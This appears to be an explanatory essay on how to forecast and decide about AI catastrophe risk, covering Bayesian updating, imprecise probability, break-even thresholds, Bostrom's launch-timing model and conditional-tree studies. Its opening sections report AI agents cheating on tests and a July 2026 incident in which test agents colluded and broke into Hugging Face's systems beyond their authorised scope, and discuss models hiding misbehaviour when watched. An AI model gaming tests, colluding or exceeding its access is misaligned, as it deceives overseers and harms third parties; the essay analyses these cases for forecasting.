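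In the table, bad behaviour greatly raises the probability of misalignment because an aligned system is assumed to misbehave only 5% of the time. Systems with no dangerous goals may cheat on tests much more often than that, because training rewards a model for passing. If 60% of harmless systems and 80% of dangerous ones would cheat, catching a system cheating raises the probability that it is misaligned only from 20% to 25%. The reported rate also includes only detected cheating, so a model that cheated more skilfully would have had a lower rate.

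A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

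The incident bears on both disputed likelihoods. It shows that AI agents can go far outside their authorised scope, together and in large numbers, without anyone telling them to. It also suggests that the agents knew they were being scored and that this affected what they did. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, and an interest in the scoring is very different from a plan to kill people. The agents also failed, in the end, to hide what they had done.

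Evidence about hidden goals is scarcer. METR's pre-release examination of Claude Opus 5.5 mainly tested whether the model could speed up AI research. METR states in its summary (2026) that the document does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Without an independent check, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own assessment. A favourable assessment is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have received one too. That might be the case, either because the model had fooled its developer or because the developer had reasons to be optimistic. An unfavourable assessment would be stronger evidence, since a company has little reason to invent one.

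### Which readings came first

Anyone can fit a theory to an incident afterwards, so what each side wrote beforehand matters. Both main texts predate the 2026 incidents.

Yudkowsky had written in 2024 that models would sometimes show bad tendencies openly, that companies would train away the visible signs, and that later models would hide the tendencies. The online appendix to his book with Soares had already listed cheating on coding tasks as a sign of alien drives. On this reading, the cheating and the break-in fall in the middle of that sequence, and a decline in such incidents would not be reassuring.

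Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and they named "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the intended task. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a clear example, and the agents' attention to how the test was scored looks related. Barnett and colleagues also predicted that developers would notice problems and correct course. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident.

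Both sides can therefore reasonably claim that they expected these incidents, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The incidents count against the view that AI agents would reliably stay within their instructions. One result is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. If developers fix problems in each version, the newest models should cheat less, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate that METR had seen in a public model. This is weak evidence of a trend, though, because it comes from a single model and the prompts may have affected the rate.

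Models' visible behaviour over the next few years may not show which view is right either. If incidents become rarer, Barnett and colleagues will see successful repairs and Yudkowsky will see the fourth stage. The two views do differ on how models will behave when they have no reason to think anyone is watching. Misbehaviour should decline there too if developers are really fixing the problem, whereas if models are learning to hide it, it should decline in tests they recognise and persist elsewhere. This comparison would be informative only if researchers could make some tests that models don't recognise, and if both sides wrote down beforehand how large a difference they expected.

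## Forecasting and deciding when the number depends on the prior

Governments and AI companies have to decide before anyone has run that comparison, so they must use probabilities that depend partly on people's priors. Some methods show how much the prior matters, and others look for a decision that people with different priors can accept.

### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster repeats a calculation with different inputs and reports all the results. Suppose people disagree about the prior for an AI catastrophe and about how strongly some new evidence points towards one. The table gives the posterior for each combination.

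| Prior | Likelihood ratio 0.9 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 18% | 43% | 71% |

The answers run from 0.9% to 71%, so nobody should quote one of them alone. In the table, disagreement about the prior matters more than disagreement about the likelihood ratio. Going from the lowest value to the highest multiplies the odds by about 25 for the prior and by 11 for the likelihood ratio.

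The weakness is that the forecaster decides which inputs to try. Someone who left out the bottom row would report a much lower risk. Varying the inputs also doesn't test the model itself. The three priors for nuclear war all assumed a constant yearly chance, so their range of 29–50% excluded the 15% and 80% that the two historians got from the same record.

### Reporting a range

A forecaster who can't justify choosing one prior can keep a set of them, update each by Bayes' theorem, and report the lowest and highest results. This is called imprecise probability. If her priors run from 1% to 20% and the likelihood ratio is 3, she reports 2.9% to 43%.

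Such a range can guide bets. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% would pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $100 if the catastrophe happens, and she would sell the same bet for $20 or more. Between those prices, she would do neither.

The economist Charles Manski's method, partial identification, starts from the data instead of a set of priors. Suppose an agency selects 400 dams but cannot inspect 40 of them, and it finds a fault in 36 of the other 360. The share of all 400 with the fault is 9% if none of the 40 has it and 19% if all of them do, so the agency can report 9–19% without assuming anything about the dams it missed. If it assumes that the fault is at least as common in those dams as in the others, the range narrows to 10–19%, and if it assumes that the fault is equally common, the answer is 10%. Readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range and use the narrowest result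 whose assumptions they accept.

For a catastrophe before 2100, we have not yet observed any of the years in question, so without assumptions the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Even assuming a constant yearly chance may not narrow the range much. For nuclear war, the rule of three still allowed anything from 0 to 95% over the next 80 years. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the same problem applies to AI, and that a precise figure picked from the range mostly reflects the framework of the person who picked it.

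### Ranges that never narrow

Critics of imprecise probability object that a very wide range may never narrow, a problem known as inertia. Suppose a forecaster's set includes every beta prior for nuclear war, so that a and b in the formula a/(a + b + n) can take any value. One of these priors has a million imaginary years of war, and after 80 quiet years it still puts the chance of war next year above 99.9%. Others put it close to zero. The range therefore stays at 0 to 100% after any number of quiet years.

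The statistician Peter Walley proposed fixing the total number of imaginary years, a + b, while leaving open how many of them contain a war. With a total of 2, the range after n quiet years runs from 0 to 2/(2 + n), so the upper end falls from 100% at the start to 17% after ten years and 2.4% after 80. With a total of 10, the upper end would still be 11% after 80 years. The forecaster can learn from the evidence again, but only because she has assumed a total, which determines how quickly she learns.

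She could instead throw out any prior that predicted the record very badly, such as the one with a million years of war. She would have to choose a cut-off, and the method would eliminate none of the priors if they all predicted the record equally well, which critics say is the case for AI.

Some defenders accept inertia because they think a person who makes no assumptions about how the past bears on the future should learn nothing from the past. This seems right, because inertia is another form of Hume's argument and of the no-free-lunch theorems. Inertia also means that a range is useful only if someone has excluded some priors, and other people can ask why they did.

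Evidence can even widen a forecaster's range of probabilities. Suppose a single forecaster's range for gold in the sealed box ran from Ada's 10% to Ben's 90%, and a fair coin "matches" the box if it lands heads and there is gold, or tails and there is none. Before the toss, she would give a match a probability of exactly 50%. After seeing the coin land, she would give it 10–90%, so learning a true fact would have left her less able to act on her forecast of a match.

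### Break-even analysis

A decision-maker often needs to know only whether the probability is above a certain threshold. If a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L in the event of a catastrophe, it is worth its cost on average when

probability of catastrophe > C / L

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and the measure removes the risk completely. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 0.1%. The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster (0.38% for AI extinction) and median AI expert (3%) should then both support it. At 10 units, the threshold is 1%, and only the expert should support it. At 40 units, the threshold is 4%, and both should oppose it. Their eightfold disagreement therefore affects the decision only if the measure costs between 3.8 and 30 units.

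A measure that removes half the risk averts half the loss, so each threshold doubles. Different measures can also affect different parts of the risk. Baum, in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, multiplies the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, by the probability that it leads to the collapse of civilisation or worse. Food stores could reduce the second probability but not the first. Baum argues that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of catastrophe. They don't need a precise one to decide on the one-unit measure.

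The method replaces one difficult number with others. Anyone using it has to decide how large the loss is, and if they count everyone who might ever live, the threshold may fall so low that almost any precaution passes. They also have to estimate what the measure would achieve. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that this is easier for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate what the risk would be if people did nothing. AI has no such baseline, since companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

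### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In the most detailed recent example, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates what would be best for people alive today under a range of probabilities that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

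(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the optimal waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. "Discounting" means valuing future years of life less, by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
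| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 1%, with discounting | None | None | 29 years | 93 years |

If the risk falls by half each year, people who put it at 50% and at 95% should wait almost equally long, so their disagreement has little effect on when to launch. In the last row, someone who puts the risk at 20% should launch at once, while someone who puts it at 50% should wait 29 years. Varying the risk shows that the speed of safety progress matters a great deal, but that speed is also very hard to estimate.

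A later model, in which decision-makers don't know the risk and can run tests, again uses a prior. Bostrom gives equal probability to seven levels of risk: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. He calls this prior agnostic, but it implies an average risk of 50% and depends on which seven levels he chose. A system with risk r passes each test with probability 1 − r. If it took a test before any further safety work, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests are much worse at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. A pass is only 1.125 times as likely when the risk is 10% as when it is 20%.

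In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's results depend on counting only the well-being of people alive today, and that Bostrom never asks whether people would consent to the gamble. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that including them could change the best timing.

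Bostrom can leave the probability unspecified only because he has fixed what counts as a loss, as a small change to the simplest model shows. If humanity's future after the present generation is worth another 10,000 years of life for each person now living, and only a failed launch would destroy it, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 12%. If that future is worth a million years per person, the limit is 0.14%, below both tournament medians.

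### Warning signs agreed in advance

All these methods accept the disagreement as it is. Rival forecasters could also try to reduce it by naming an observation in advance and saying how it would change their forecasts. The essay on non-canonical probabilities recommends this and gives the example of an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. The essay adds that the two sides must agree on both the observation and the direction in which it should move their forecasts. Otherwise, they may both see it happen and move further apart.

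Here is how a good sign would work for Ada and Ben, who give an AI catastrophe 1% and 20%.

| | Chance that the sign appears | Probability of catastrophe if it appears | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 5% | 15% | 0.26% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 5% |

Each person's two possible answers average out to their present one, as consistency requires. The gap between Ada and Ben is now 19 percentage points, and it will shrink to 15 if the sign appears and to about 5 if it doesn't. The sign works well because Ben expects it and Ada doesn't, so either outcome will surprise one of them.

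### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for real signs of this kind. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

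Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75 questions, taking about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then worked for about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 concerned experts each answered a few chosen at random. Everyone estimated how probable the event was and how probable they would consider extinction if the event happened.

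McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a person should expect its answer to change their mind. A question about a dramatic event scores poorly if the event will almost certainly not happen. By the superforecasters' estimates, the interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Those about later dates were eleven times as informative, but there were so few people that this difference could easily be due to chance.

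A question can be nine times better than the popular ones and still reduce uncertainty very little. On average, the answer to the best question about 2030 would remove only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction and 1.3% of the experts'. The experts expected to learn much more from questions about 2050 to 2070, but many decisions about AI will have been made long before then.

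The next table gives the average factor by which each event would multiply people's estimates of the probability of extinction. Before the events, the superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25% and the experts' was 17%.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, experts or developers conclude that a leading AI deceived people, after a costly incident | 3.2 | 1.1 |
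| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes tests of alignment | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Any of the first three events would make both groups more worried, so these could serve as agreed warning signs. Either of the last two would make one group more worried and the other less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may take the absence of an aligned AGI in 2070 to mean that there is no AGI at all, which would be reassuring.

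The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, whose probability would rise from 0.1% to 10%. On average, the other seven would barely change theirs. Because one group has only eight people and the other has four to six answers per question, the table is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a list of signs to watch.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four bad events: the first, third and fourth in the table, and a disaster in which AI kills more than a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the danger. By then their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened, which is still below the experts' initial estimate.

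In the follow-up study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that no single question closes the gap because people who expected one answer to bring them together would probably disagree less already. They also found that the two groups mostly differed in which questions they found informative. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. One question, whether their own peers would change their minds, was informative for both groups, but agreement reached that way could be imitation.

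Ambiguous wording can also make it hard to agree on how a question resolves. The full question about power-seeking counts hacking as one of the behaviours, but it also requires that developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million. People could disagree about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face qualifies, depending on whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the AI behind them. No one knows yet whether forecasters will change their minds as they predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

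### Decision rules for a range

If the range is still wide when a decision is due, people need a rule for choosing. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is either 0.38% or 3%, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A full measure costs 10 units and removes the risk. A partial measure costs 5 units and removes 80% of it. The table gives the average loss from each option, including the cost of any measure taken.

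| Option | Loss if the risk is 0.38% | Loss if the risk is 3% | Largest regret | Loss with 95% weight on 0.38% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 3.8 | 30 | 20 | **5.1** |
| Partial measure | 5.8 | 11 | **2.0** | 6.0 |
| Full measure | 10 | **10** | 6.2 | 10 |

Someone who prepares for the worst case looks only at the column for 3% and chooses the full measure. The partial measure has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is an option's loss minus the loss from the best option at that level of risk. Someone who gives 95% weight to the lower figure and minimises expected loss does nothing.

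The worst-case rule considers only the most alarming estimate, so whoever supplies that estimate controls the decision. The rule can also lead to rejecting a protective measure, because someone may argue that the measure itself could cause a catastrophe.

Minimising regret is less extreme, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a fourth option loses 40 units if the risk is 0.38% and only 4 if it is 3%. Its largest regret is 36, too high for it to be chosen. But adding it raises the partial measure's regret to 7 if the risk is 3%, so the full measure now has the smallest maximum regret.

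Using expected loss avoids both problems but brings back the disputed prior. Even so, doing nothing is best only for someone who gives the 3% figure less than about a 9% chance of being right, and people may find it easier to argue about that probability than about the risk itself.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making forecasts of AI extinction or companies using them, but they think these forecasts lack a sound basis, so governments shouldn't base burdensome policies on them. If a government restricted the release of open AI models, for example, much of the burden would fall on the companies and users who benefit from those models, and they could fairly ask for better reasons than someone's guess.

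Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers can interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. A break-even threshold would help by showing whether 15% is high enough to justify a particular measure.

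The opposing argument is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If it rejects a measure that costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is acting as though the probability of that loss were below 1%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument against philosophers who dismiss AI risk. It argues that they must either be confident the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk, and that both positions are unreasonable. The paper puts the chance of superintelligence within five years at at least 1% and argues that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it. It concludes that this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

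Two commenters gave estimates of the chance of superintelligence per decade, neither of which came from data. One answered that the chance is far below 1% in any given decade, and that researchers can't usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The other started with a 25% chance over the next century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, then divided by five to be cautious, which still left 0.5%.

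The argument also justifies only limited spending on prevention. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk is 0.1%. With a loss of 1,000 units, that justifies spending 1 unit on prevention but not 10. The post leaves open what form the precautions should take, so one can accept the argument and still reject a ban on AI development.

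Narayanan and Kapoor would also accept some measures with small downsides, provided they suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked why the same policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and the reader objected that people who consider the risk unknowable can't be confident of that.

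The reader's first point shows that the test is biased. A measure that costs 10 units and whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe fails automatically, even if the true risk is 3%. Only measures with other benefits, such as better security against ordinary hackers, can pass.

But people who reject a measure don't always think the risk is low. A jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because the law requires strong evidence before the state takes away a person's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar standard for restrictions on AI. A government could adopt it and still believe that the risk is 3%. It would then be accepting an average loss of 30 units to avoid a cost of 10, and it would owe an explanation both to the people exposed to the risk and to those who would have paid for the measure.
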